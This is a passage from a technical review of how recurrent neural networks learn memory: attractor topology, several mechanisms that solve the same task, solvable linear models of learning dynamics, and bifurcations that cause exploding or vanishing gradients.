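The amount of noise changed the attractors in the simplest task. With a noise variance of 0.1, trained networks had a single attractor at zero input and added up the evidence but slowly lost it once the input stopped. With a variance of 1, they had two attractors at zero input and could hold their answer indefinitely. At the lower noise level, the learning rule did affect topology, with a silhouette score of 0.45, so the paper's title is slightly too strong.

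These effects weakened as the task became more complex. Among networks trained by backpropagation at three noise levels, the score for how well attractor topology separated the levels was 0.23 with one input, 0.10 with two, and about zero with three or more. McMahan and colleagues suggest that a more complex task leaves fewer possible solutions.

### Several mechanisms for one task

Even very small networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in a set time. Some learned a stable fixed point near the target, so the state arrived and stayed. Others learned a limit cycle, an attracting loop, that passed near the target at the right moment. In a third group, the state passed through the target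 once and then decayed to zero. All three solutions can have equally low error because the error depends only on where the state is at the set time.

Turner and colleagues also analyze a linear version with only two time steps, which makes it easy to see how solutions can be cut off from one another. The weight matrix W must satisfy W²(1, 0) = (0, 1). One solution rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. Another rotates it by 225 degrees, which also ends a quarter-turn from the start because 450 = 360 + 90. Multiplying out W² shows that every solution must satisfy

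w₂₁(w₁₁ + w₂₂) = 1

where w₂₁ is the weight from the first unit to the second, and w₁₁ and w₂₂ are the weights from each unit to itself. The sum w₁₁ + w₂₂ is 1.41 for the first rotation and −1.41 for the second. A gradual change from one to the other would have to take the sum through zero, where the equation can't hold. The network would therefore have to fail the task on the way, and gradient descent, which tries to reduce the error, tends to stay on the side where it began.

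In the original nonlinear task, some solutions form isolated islands like these. Others lie on a continuous stretch that a bifurcation crosses, so networks on that stretch can also work differently from each other.

Larger networks showed the same variety. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks: deciding which of two pulses was stronger, deciding which of two intervals was longer, and reproducing an interval. In the third task, a "ready" pulse and a "set" pulse mark out an interval, and the network must produce a "go" pulse after an equal wait. One network followed separate paths during the interval and the wait. Another used a single path for both. It began a countdown from the longest possible interval at "ready", and the "set" pulse moved it to a different point in the same countdown. This network produced a "go" pulse even if "set" never came.

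To sort all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph of the states it could reach and the inputs that moved it between them. Four types of graph covered 93 per cent of the networks that reproduced intervals. The proportions of each type varied with the architecture, and the most common type among GRUs didn't occur in any of the 400 standard networks.

Memory tasks have several solutions too. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to take in two noisy patterns one after the other, remember them across delays, and give a response that depended on both. They then stopped each trial at the end of a delay and let the network run on without input, which revealed four mechanisms:

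| Mechanism | Networks | What happens when the network runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | The state stays where it is |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | The state drifts slowly to a fixed point that stores no memory |
| Limit cycle | 182 | The state settles into a cycle |
| Mixed | 105 | Either a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the pattern |

These differences affect performance outside the training conditions. Networks with direct fixed points were unaffected when the delay was five times as long as in training. Those with indirect fixed points tolerated up to twice the training delay, then gradually lost the memory. But when Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to the first pattern, the direct networks failed much sooner, because the noise pushed the state into the wrong basin of attraction.

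Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to networks that had already learned, whereas McMahan and colleagues trained their networks with noise and found that they developed more attractors. The two results seem hard to reconcile, but they are consistent if attractors protect a memory once the network has formed it but don't prevent noisy evidence from producing the wrong memory.

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) investigated what determines which mechanism a network learns. Their main experiments used more than 35,000 networks. Each network received one of two cues and, after a delay, responded on the matching output. In some networks, the state moved slowly along a series of slow points during the delay. In others, it followed a limit cycle that brought it to the response at the right time. The outputs were equivalent during the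 trial, but a network with a limit cycle would keep responding periodically if left running.

Longer delays made limit cycles more common, and so did requiring the networks to be silent for a short time after responding. With this seemingly trivial change to the task, slow-point solutions disappeared from the large-scale experiments and the successful networks used limit cycles.

The learning rate also mattered. In simple models of the two mechanisms, training fails above a maximum learning rate, which falls as the delay T grows. This maximum scales as T⁻⁴ to T⁻⁵ for slow points and as T⁻² to T⁻³ for limit cycles, so doubling the delay divides it by 16 to 32 for slow points but only by 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At long delays, a learning rate can easily be too high for slow points but low enough for limit cycles. In the large networks, the maximum also followed a power law in T, with an exponent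 of about −2.4 for the original task and about −1.6 with the added silence. The second exponent is outside the range from the simple models, so those models are only a rough guide.

### The pull towards simple solutions

Networks can perform the same task equally well using different mechanisms, which researchers call *solution degeneracy*. The term comes from biology, where structurally different circuits can have the same function. Degeneracy need not affect every part of a network. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task, but the units that generated the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest in most training runs. Researchers need to compare many runs to distinguish such regular features from accidents.

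Even thousands of runs show only the solutions that training tends to find, which may be a small part of those that would work. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) searched for others in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They first trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All the networks trained on the context task developed line attractors, and those trained on MemoryPro developed the ring that Driscoll and colleagues had described. Qian and Pehlevan attribute these results to a *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to produce solutions made from a few simple parts, such as fixed points.

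To find other solutions, they trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty, which was high if a linear map could reproduce the first network's activity from the second's. They first removed the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that give the right answers must share it. If they had instead penalized predicting the second network's activity from the first's, the second could have kept the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. They then trained a third network to differ from both.

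On the flip-flop, the second network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight outputs. The third had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all of these were unstable. Both networks still remembered the last pulse on each input, with small imperfections in the output. Their states kept oscillating, and the changing pattern of activity stored the memory. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity evolves instead of the shape it traces, also placed these networks far from the ordinary ones.

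The alternative networks usually did worse than ordinary ones under the training conditions, but they did better in some harder conditions. The third network had a moderate advantage on the flip-flop task when the noise was high, and the second did better on MemoryPro when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high. The results show that a network can perform the flip-flop task without any of the eight attractors, but not how common such solutions are, because there was only one network for each round of the procedure.

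Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, offer an explanation for why ordinary training keeps finding attractors. They analyze a linear network that receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a delay τ, but can output anything at other times. They compare solutions by measures such as the sum of the squared weights and the total squared activity that each requires.

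If only the weights are penalized, the best recurrent matrix has rank one, so the recurrent connections act along a single direction. The network stores the number along that direction, much as it would on a line attractor. Gradient descent from small starting weights reaches a similar solution. If only activity is penalized, a good solution is a chain of units that pass the signal along and amplify it, so that activity stays low for most of the delay and peaks when the answer is read out. The activity penalty for a chain of N units can approach πτ/N. For a single decaying direction aligned with the readout, the penalty can't fall below about 2.7τ, so the penalty for a chain of 100 units can be almost 90 times smaller.

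The chain pays for this by being sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the activity caused by a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small push to each unit at time t would change the final output. The network is linear and its final output must be 1, so q(t) · x(t) = 1 throughout the delay. When x is small, q must be large. If E_x and E_q are the total squared sizes of the two, it follows that

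E_x E_q ≥ τ².

For the chain of 100 units, E_x is about 0.03τ, so E_q must be at least 32τ. For the single decaying direction with the lowest activity cost, E_q is only τ.

Qian and Pehlevan trained networks with tanh units to remember one of two stimuli. Networks with a strong penalty on weights stored the stimuli in separate stable fixed points. When the penalty on activity was large enough relative to the penalty on weights, solutions based on stable fixed points disappeared. The attractors in a trained network therefore depend partly on how strongly training penalises weights relative to activity.

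### When a task does fix the attractors

The studies that found universal attractors mostly used different tasks from those that found several mechanisms. Turner and colleagues point out that Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose tasks that require an informative output at every moment, while their own tasks required one only at the end. Turner and colleagues also tested the context task and found that networks differed in degree but not in kind.

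This conjecture is good, but it can't be the whole explanation. McMahan and colleagues required an answer only at the end of the trial, and with enough noise their networks still shared an attractor topology. In MemoryPro the network outputs the stored direction only after the delay, yet ordinary training reliably produces a ring. A delay of unpredictable length doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. Turner and colleagues varied the delay between 5 and 24 steps in their two-pulse task, and some networks used slow points while others used limit cycles. It seems more likely that continuous output, noise and additional contexts each rule out some solutions, and that several mechanisms remain possible when a task has too few of these requirements.

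Some of the disagreement also comes from the criteria used to compare networks. McMahan and colleagues count a state as an attractor only if it moves by less than 10⁻⁸ in a step, and by that standard their low-noise and high-noise networks have different attractors. But both groups also have a line of slow points, so they might look much more alike under the looser criterion of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who include slow points in their analysis. Testing networks beyond the training conditions will make them look less alike, by revealing differences that the original task can't.

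Where the studies agree, their findings apply only to the solutions that ordinary training finds. The flip-flop task is the clearest case of universal topology, but networks can also perform it without stable fixed points. So the task and the training procedure together determine the attractors.

### The same end by different routes

Even if training helps determine a network's attractors, we can't always infer from them how the network learned. In the noisy tasks, a genetic algorithm that never computes a gradient led to the same attractor topology as backpropagation, so we can't tell from the topology which learning rule was used.

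Networks can solve the same task equally well by different mechanisms, which is called degeneracy. Neither the task nor the final error then explains why a particular network has its mechanism, so the explanation must include something about how training began or proceeded. For example, Ghazizadeh and Ching found that strong feedback in the initial network favoured direct fixed points, while weak feedback led only to indirect fixed points and limit cycles.

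A network's mechanism may change during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed a small network that began with a line of slow points. The line gradually curved, and after further training the network had a limit cycle. If training had stopped sooner, the network would have fallen into a different category, so the proportion of networks in each category of a survey depends partly on when the researchers stop training.

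Qian and Pehlevan use costs to explain the advantages of an amplifying chain, but they leave how a network could learn one for future work. A rule that steadily shrinks every weight would favour the persistent solution, and it would need only a connection's own weight to update that connection. It is much less clear what local rule could build the chain.

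## Solvable models of how memory is learned

Ordinary training tends to find solutions that use attractors and slow directions, even when the task has other solutions. To explain how training arrives at attractors and slow directions, theorists need equations for how the weights change during training. Nobody can solve these equations for most networks, so progress has come mainly from networks simple enough that the equations reduce to a few variables.

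### Simple processing, complicated learning

The usual simplification is to remove the squashing function. In the resulting *linear* network, doubling the input doubles the output, and the effects of separate inputs add up. If u is the vector of input weights, W the matrix of recurrent weights and v the vector of output weights, an input from k steps ago contributes v · W^k u to the present output. A linear network can't be a flip-flop because it can't have two separate stable states, but it can hold a graded value for a time determined by the eigenvalues of W.

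Learning remains nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights. Suppose a single unit has an input weight u and an output weight v, both equal to 0.01. A small change in u alters the product uv by a hundredth as much, so the error barely changes and gradient descent moves both weights slowly. As either weight grows, changes to the other affect the output more, so the other grows faster. Even a network that does trivial processing can therefore learn slowly for a long time and then quickly.

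Most of these theories also assume *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small updates. It turns training into a set of differential equations.

Theorists distinguish two ways in which a recurrent network can learn. In *rich* learning, training reorganises the network's internal dynamics. In *lazy* learning, the network mostly reuses the internal dynamics it had at the start. Both can bring the error close to zero.

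### One eigenvalue leaves the rest behind

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out both kinds of learning for one memory task. The input is white noise, a random signal whose values at different moments are unrelated. The target output is a weighted sum of all past inputs, in which an input from time t ago has weight e^(−c\*t). The constant c\* sets how fast the network should forget. The memory time is 1/c\*, so c\* = 0.2 gives a memory time of 5.

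In this continuous-time model, a unit's activity decays at rate 1 without feedback. Feedback slows the decay to a rate of c = 1 − λ along an eigenvector of the recurrent matrix (scaled for network size) with eigenvalue λ, so a memory time, 1/c, of 5 needs an eigenvalue of 0.8. The initial weights are random, with typical size σ, which spreads the eigenvalues over a disk of radius σ around zero. With σ = 0.2, no direction starts with a memory time much above 1.25.

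If σ is small, learning begins with an alignment phase, in which

du/ds ≈ v/(1 + c\*) and dv/ds ≈ u/(1 + c\*)

where s is training time. Each vector grows towards the other. Their sum increases exponentially while their difference shrinks, so both end up pointing along the average of their starting directions. The recurrent matrix grows along the same direction, which pushes one eigenvalue out of the disk and leaves the others almost where they were. Theorists call it an *outlier eigenvalue*. For c\* = 0.2, the formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives an escape time of about 1.9 when σ = 0.2 and 3.3 when σ = 0.02. Starting weights ten times smaller delay the escape by less than a factor of two.

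After alignment, two numbers are enough to describe the network: the common size u of the input and output weights, and the decay rate c of the outlier's direction. The network's response to a brief pulse is u²e^(−ct), and the two numbers follow

du/ds = u [2/(c + c\*) − u²/c]

dc/ds = u² [u²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c\*)²].

Both brackets are zero at u = 1 and c = c\*, where the network reproduces the target exactly. The factor u² in the second equation slows the learning of memory while the input and output weights are small, because holding a signal longer helps little until the network can get it in and out. With c\* = 0.2, c falls at a rate of 0.014 when u = 0.1 and c = 1, but at a rate of 1.7 when u = 1 and c = 0.6.

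Bordelon and colleagues compared these equations with a simulated network of 250 units, using c\* = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, and the outlier closely followed the predicted path. The finished network is a slightly leaky line attractor. According to the equations, training made just one slow direction because growth reinforces itself along the single direction that the input and output weights come to share.

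### Most of the memory arrives at the end

Because c appears squared in the denominators, learning speeds up as the memory gets longer. A limiting case shows how extreme this can be. Hold u at 1 and let the target decay rate c\* go to zero, so that the network should never forget. The equation for c becomes dc/ds = −3/(2c²), and its solution is

c(s) = (c(0)³ − 9s/2)^(1/3)

until c reaches 0, where it stays. From c(0) = 1, this takes 2/9 of a unit of training time, or about 0.222.

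| Training time s | Share of training | Decay rate c | Memory time 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.111 | 50% | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 0.200 | 90% | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 0.220 | 99% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 0.2220 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.2222 | 100% | 0 | unlimited |

After nine-tenths of the training, the memory time has only just doubled. Nearly all of the gain comes at the end, although c never jumps. The network has a single fixed point, at zero, until the last moment, so this kind of sudden improvement doesn't need a bifurcation along the way.

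The error can lag even further behind the weights. With u = 1 and a small but non-zero target of c\* = 0.01, the error is 48.5 at c = 1, 36.8 at c = 0.1, and zero at c = 0.01. At c = 0.1, c has covered more than nine-tenths of the distance to its target, but the error is still three-quarters of its original size. By then, more than 99 per cent of the time needed to get close to the target has passed.

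Bordelon and colleagues offer the limiting case as a minimal model of the long plateaus and rapid convergence that others had seen in training. Fixing u removes the alignment phase and part of the interaction that follows. They conjecture that the full equations, with u free to change, also have a well-defined limit as c\* goes to zero, but they haven't derived it. Learning in the full model also starts slowly because small weights take time to align. So even in this simple network, a flat error curve could mean that learning has barely begun, or that the decay rate has been falling without yet changing the output much.

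### When the memory is already there

Larger starting weights can make the outlier unnecessary. In an infinitely large network, lazy learning can solve the task exactly when

1 − σ < c\* < 1 + σ,

that is, when the eigenvalue the task needs lies inside the disk of eigenvalues the network started with. (σ must also be below 1, or the activity explodes before training begins.) With σ = 0.5, a network can lazily learn memory times of up to 2. A memory time of 100 would need σ above 0.99, so long memories leave very little room for lazy learning.

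In a simulation with σ = 0.98 and a target eigenvalue of 0.7, none of the eigenvalues visibly moved. The network fitted the target by mixing many decay rates that were already present. The error curves of networks with 4,000 units matched the lazy theory well. In networks of 250 units, the change in the recurrent weights rose gradually around the predicted threshold instead of suddenly. A gradual rise is expected at that size and with limited training.

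A network that learned richly and one that learned lazily can therefore produce the same output on the same task with quite different dynamics. The rich network holds its memory along one slow direction, while the lazy network spreads it over many and its activity tends to align poorly with its output. This solution degeneracy is known to come from the size of the starting weights. The task also allows other solutions. Bordelon and colleagues show that a chain of units, similar to Qian and Pehlevan's, can do the task with an error that falls exponentially with the number of units.

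### Several things to learn at once

The theory becomes much harder when the network has to learn more than one decay rate. If the target memory oscillates as it fades, like e^(−c\*t) cos(ω\*t), the network needs a pair of complex eigenvalues. For c\* = 0.1 and ω\* = 1, these lie 1.35 from zero, outside the disk of any stable starting network, so lazy learning is impossible. When Bordelon and colleagues started such a network from very small weights (σ = 0.05), one eigenvalue left the disk along the negative real axis, another followed it, and the two collided and moved apart as a complex pair. The reduced equations don't predict this escape, but they work if both eigenvalues start outside the disk. In that case, a two-unit model reproduced the path of a 250-unit network. With three decay rates to learn, the outlying eigenvalues collided, separated and collided again, which the theory doesn't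 cover.

Another approach avoids these collisions by assuming that the task splits into components that don't affect one another. Proca and colleagues introduced this framework for recurrent networks in 2025, and *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson, 2026) extends it. The network reads a sequence of T inputs and then gives one answer. Each component of the task has its own input weight a, recurrent weight b and output weight d, so an input k steps before the last contributes d b^k a to the answer. Let r_k be how strongly the target depends on that input. Learning stops when d b^k a equals r_k for every k, or when the match can get no closer.

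These equations imply that the network learns strong components before weak ones, and dependence on recent inputs before dependence on older ones. Suppose that a and d start at 0.05 and b starts at 0. If the target depends only on the last input, the product ad reaches half its final value after 3.0 units of training time when r_0 = 1, and after 5.3 units when r_0 = 0.5. If the target depends only on the input before the last, a and d barely change until b has grown, and b initially grows at a rate of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, even when r_1 = 1.

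So far the inputs have been uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real sequences. Fokam and colleagues allow successive inputs to have a correlation ρ and find that, from small weights, b grows into a lasting positive memory only if

r_1/r_0 > ρ.

The present input already carries some information about the previous one, and memory is useful only if the task needs more than that. Fokam and colleagues worked through a task of 20 inputs in which r_k = 0.6^k:

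| Correlation ρ | Where b settles | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Remembers as much as the task asks |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | Remembers less |
| 0.6 | 0 | Builds a little memory, then removes it |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | Responds to changes in the input |

The finished network in the third row contains no trace of the memory it briefly had. Fokam and colleagues also report that the threshold held in nineteen real data series, including weather records, brain recordings and sunspot counts. But the networks are still linear, and the theory assumes that the weights are aligned with the components of the task from the beginning, whereas in the work of Bordelon and colleagues this alignment has to develop during the alignment phase.

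### Noise inside the network

Unlike neurons, the units in all of these models have no noise. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) adds random noise to every unit and otherwise keeps nearly the same set-up as Bordelon and colleagues. The noise can be stronger in some directions of state space than in others.

Even a little noise changes the direction in which the weights align. Without noise, the starting weights determine that direction. Input and output weights grow more slowly along noisy directions, and because the growth is exponential, small differences in rate lead to large differences in size. For c\* = 0.2 and a natural decay rate of 1, the theory gives a growth rate of 0.83 along a direction with almost no noise and 0.62 along one with a noise level of 1. By the time the weights along the less noisy direction have grown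 a thousandfold, those along the other have grown about 170-fold. The network comes to use the least noisy direction available, more or less regardless of its starting weights. Different networks therefore end up with similar memories, which removes some of the solution degeneracy.

Noise also makes the input and output weights unequal. The task fixes only their product, but large output weights amplify the noise, so training keeps strengthening the input weights and weakening the output weights. Without a penalty on large weights, this continues indefinitely.

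With such a penalty, the network can't escape the noise in this way, and above a critical noise level it does best to produce no output at all. The formula of Vastola and Rajan gives a critical level of about 2.15 for c\* = 1 and a penalty strength of 0.2. Training fails differently if the input and output weights are frozen at 1 and only the recurrent weights are trained. At a noise level of 1.25, the best decay rate is then three times the target. At a noise level of 3 or above, no finite rate is best, and training keeps shortening the memory indefinitely.

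The predictions about alignment seem more likely to hold in realistic networks than the exact thresholds, which come from a linear network with white-noise input, tiny starting weights and a single decay rate to learn. Vastola and Rajan suggest extending the theory to nonlinear networks by linearising them around a fixed point. But a linear theory can't describe changes such as the shift from one attractor to two that McMahan and colleagues found with noisier inputs.

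Gradient flow leaves out another source of randomness, the training updates. *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) models how these updates affect the range of memory times in gated networks such as the LSTM. In this model, the systematic part of each update pulls long memory times back towards the typical one, while rare, very large fluctuations push a few of them far above it. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the network keeps a broad range of memory times and the influence of old inputs fades slowly. The experiments support part of this account. A network with frozen gates kept forgetting exponentially even after Livi injected large fluctuations into its updates, whereas a network with one trainable gate per unit had both the broad range and the large fluctuations. However, Livi assumes the random process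 instead of deriving it from the weights, and presents it as one possible route to long memory.

### Differences that activity hides

Two networks that behave identically can still learn differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by an input weight m and an output weight z gives the same output for every input whether m = z = 1 or m = 0.25 and z = 4, because the product mz is 1 in both cases. Under gradient flow, however, the product changes at a rate proportional to m² + z², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second. Given the same new task, the second network therefore starts learning about eight times as fast.

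Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, generalise this to recurrent networks of rank one, whose recurrent weight matrix is built from just two vectors, u and v. In a *low-rank network* like this, the dynamics reduce to a few variables, however many units there are. The network also has an input vector m and an output vector z. In the linear case, its behaviour depends only on four of the overlaps between these vectors (z · m, z · u, v · m and v · u). How it learns also depends on the overlaps m · u and z · v and the lengths of the four vectors. Ger and Barak call the first four quantities *loss-visible* and the other six *loss-invisible*.

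Two networks had the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Their activity and outputs were identical, and adding noise to the input didn't reveal a difference. When both were trained on a memory task like that of Bordelon and colleagues, only one went through a long plateau. Ten equations, one for each quantity, reproduced both learning curves.

This finding means that even a complete description of a network's dynamics at one checkpoint, including its fixed points and trajectories, isn't enough to predict how training will change it next. The prediction also requires knowing some aspects of the weights that don't affect the network's current activity.

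The invisible quantities can also preserve a trace of earlier training, but they don't always. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. Gradient flow in this network conserves a combination of the weights, which links the invisible quantities to the visible ones. Random errors in the training targets removed this link, as did training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

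Ger and Barak extend this theory to units with a squashing function, which brings it closer to the networks of the earlier sections than any other learning theory here. The squashing function makes the lengths of m and u and their overlap visible, leaving only three invisible quantities. When they trained a nonlinear network on a one-bit flip-flop, the theory closely matched its error curve. They also trained 20 simulated networks on either the flip-flop or an integration task, then trained all of them on a third task. With a little noise added to the measurements, a classifier could identify the first task from the invisible quantities, but did no better than chance with the visible ones.

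The 20 networks, though, were solutions of the ten equations rather than full networks. The nonlinear theory is exact only for infinitely many units whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The distribution stayed close to Gaussian at small learning rates, but larger rates and Adam caused discrepancies. The theory also requires the recurrent matrix to stay at rank one, whereas most researchers train the whole matrix.

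### Out of chaos

Researchers analyze large random networks with a different method, *mean-field theory*. In a network of thousands of randomly connected units, the total input to each unit behaves like random noise. They can therefore replace the network with a single typical unit driven by noise, then solve for noise statistics consistent with the activity the unit produces.

*Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rivkind and Barak, 2015) used the method on trained networks before others applied it to learning. In its model, a random network receives its own output as input, and training adjusts only the output weights so that the output stays at chosen values. With M target values, M eigenvalues determine whether the output returns to its target after a small disturbance. For a single target, the theory predicts that the output is always stable if the units use tanh, and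 always unstable if they use ReLU with a positive threshold. Simulations with 3,000 units supported the predicted eigenvalues. The shape of the activation function can therefore determine whether a trained network has an attractor, an effect that theories of linear units leave out.

Vaidya's theory of the transition out of chaos describes a similar network as it learns. The theory centres on the correlation between the network's current and recent activity, which in the chaotic state fades within 20 to 30 time units (one unit is the natural decay time of a neuron's activity). The equation for this fading has the same form as the one for a ball rolling in a valley. As learning strengthens the feedback from the output, the valley becomes shallower, and when it vanishes the irregular fluctuations stop. For the connection strength Vaidya simulated, this happens when the output is at 20 per cent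 of its target, so chaos ends long before the task is learned.

Vaidya tested the theory on 33 runs of a tanh network with 5,000 units. The average output and correlations agreed well with the predictions, and the fluctuations disappeared at about the predicted output. However, the runs began to learn at very different times, which the theory doesn't explain. Vaidya shifted the runs in time so that they all reached 80 per cent of the target together, which guarantees some of the agreement around that point. The network is large and nonlinear, but it only learns to produce a constant value, and Vaidya leaves learning in the recurrent connections for future work.

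### When outputs change the next inputs

In every model so far, the inputs are independent of what the network does, but an animal that moves changes what it sees next. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) studies this difference with a simple control problem in which a network must push a moving mass to a target position and hold it there. The network receives the mass's position but not its velocity.

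Two tanh networks of 100 units started with the same weights. One learned in a closed loop, by controlling the mass. The other learned in an open loop, by imitating an already trained network's responses to random inputs. Both ended with similar control strategies but went through different stages of learning. The closed-loop network improved quickly, reached a plateau and then improved again. The open-loop network at first improved in much the same way, but then went through a period when it would have controlled the mass very badly. Its training error barely reflected this, because small errors in imitation can have large effects once they feed back through the environment.

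The theory explains the plateau. The closed-loop network first learns to push the mass back toward the target, with a force of −k₁ times its displacement. This helps in the short run, but the mass overshoots. The eigenvalues of the network and mass together are 1 ± i√k₁, and their magnitude, √(1 + k₁), is above 1 for any positive k₁, so the swings grow. With k₁ = 0.04, they grow 2.7 times as large over a 50-step training episode.

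To stop the swings, the network has to oppose the velocity as well. Adding a force of −k₂ times the velocity makes the squared magnitude of the eigenvalues 1 + k₁ − k₂, as long as the mass still oscillates. With k₁ = 0.04 and k₂ = 0.1, the swings shrink to about a fifth of their size over 50 steps. But the network doesn't receive the velocity as an input, so its recurrent weights have to learn to estimate it from past positions. This happens during the plateau, which ends when the eigenvalues of the combined system fall below 1 in magnitude. The network's own eigenvalues wouldn't show this moment, because stability depends on the network and the mass together.

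Ger and Barak's mathematical analysis assumes a linear network with rank-one recurrent weights and fixed input weights. The tanh networks, trained without these restrictions, went through the same stages, as did networks trained on a more realistic motor task, where Ger and Barak also note a resemblance to the stages of human learning. These results support the sequence of stages more strongly than the exact equations. In Ger and Barak's study, a plateau ends as a system crosses from instability to stability, whereas the memory of Bordelon and colleagues' network can lengthen abruptly while the network remains stable.

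## Why learning can change suddenly

At a fixed learning rate, gradient descent moves the weights slowly where the gradient is small and quickly where it is large. A long plateau followed by rapid improvement therefore means the gradient grew. In a recurrent network, the gradient depends on the state trajectory, because the backward pass runs through the same steps that the state went through. So a change in the dynamics can speed up learning, stop it, or undo what the network has learned.

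### How gradients vanish and explode

Let s(t) be the derivative of the state h(t) with respect to one weight. By the chain rule,

s(t+1) = J(t) s(t) + d(t)

where J(t) is the Jacobian at step t and d(t) is the weight's direct effect on that step alone. An effect from earlier in the sequence reaches the present only through a product of Jacobians, one for each step in between. If the Jacobians mostly shrink displacements, the product soon becomes tiny and the gradient *vanishes*. If they mostly stretch displacements, the gradient *explodes*.

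The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)) can do both:

| w | Starting state | Derivative of the state after 20 steps with respect to the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.00000001 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3,325 |

Raising w from 1.0 to 1.5 makes a fading memory permanent, but for a unit that starts at 0.8 it also makes this derivative about three million times smaller. An attractor protects a memory because the Jacobians shrink any disturbance, and the same Jacobians shrink the gradient. The more firmly a state settles into an attractor, the less we can learn from a later error about the input that put it there. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described this conflict in their 1994 paper, *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult*.

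The most recent steps still contribute to the gradient, so it doesn't vanish entirely. At w = 1.5, the settled state has a derivative of 0.37 with respect to w, but 99 per cent of that comes from the last five steps. Training can still move the attractors, but the gradient contains almost no information about how the network should have responded to an input 20 steps earlier.

### Cliffs in the loss

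Training can go wrong when it crosses a bifurcation, even with a single unit. Suppose w stays at 1.5, the unit starts at −0.86, and training adjusts only a constant input b. As b rises from 0, the lower attractor moves from −0.86 up to −0.58. At b = 0.2075, it meets the unstable fixed point and both disappear in a *saddle-node bifurcation*. For any larger b, the state eventually settles near +0.92.

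If the target is 0 and the sequence is long, no value of b can bring the unit to the target from this starting point. Its closest output is −0.58, which gives a squared error of 0.33, and increasing b slightly from there raises the error to about 0.85. Eisenmann and colleagues credit Doya's 1992 paper with the observations that the loss can jump at a bifurcation and that the jump can make the desired output permanently unreachable.

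The gradient also grows before the jump. At a stable fixed point of a one-unit network, s stops changing, so the recursion gives

s = d/(1 − λ)

where λ is the slope of the update rule there. The derivative of the settled state with respect to b is 0.43 at b = 0 and 4.4 at b = 0.2. At the bifurcation λ reaches 1 and the derivative becomes infinite. So the same attractor that blocks gradients from distant inputs can produce huge gradients when it is about to disappear.

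Pascanu and colleagues later discussed the link between bifurcations and steep cliffs in the loss of recurrent networks, but the early evidence was mixed. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance but found none, while in 2022 Rehmer and Kroll observed large gradients at bifurcations.

### Two theorems

Eisenmann and colleagues supported these observations with proofs for networks of ReLU units. In these networks, the update rule is linear as long as no unit's activity changes sign. A network of M units therefore has 2^M regions of state space, each with its own linear rule.

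The first theorem concerns a *degenerate transcritical bifurcation*, in which a stable fixed point or cycle goes to infinity as one of its eigenvalues reaches 1. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies a positive state by p and then adds 1. Its fixed point is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to p is 1/(1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the fixed point is 10 and the derivative is 100. At p = 0.99, they are 100 and 10,000. At p = 1, there is no fixed point, and the state grows without limit. The theorem is that the gradient goes to infinity in this way in networks of any size, for every starting state in the basin of attraction.

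The derivative is infinite only for an infinitely long sequence. If the unit starts at 0 with p = 1 and runs for 100 steps, the derivative is 4,950, which is still large enough to ruin an ordinary training step.

The second theorem concerns a *border-collision bifurcation*, in which a stable fixed point or cycle reaches the border between two regions and changes its behaviour or disappears. Suppose the unit multiplies positive states by p = 0.5 and negative states by 1.5, then adds b. For positive b, it has a stable fixed point at 2b and an unstable one at −2b. As b falls to 0, the two points meet at the border and vanish. The derivative of the stable point with respect to p is 4b, which also falls to 0 because p multiplies the unit's activity, so changing p has no effect when that activity is zero.

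The theorem is stated for every parameter, but its proof considers only weights that multiply the vanishing activity. In this example, the derivative with respect to b remains 2 until the fixed points meet, so training could still change b. A third type of bifurcation, the *degenerate flip*, occurs when an eigenvalue of a fixed point reaches −1. It coincides with a border collision of a two-state cycle, so Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that it makes gradients vanish too.

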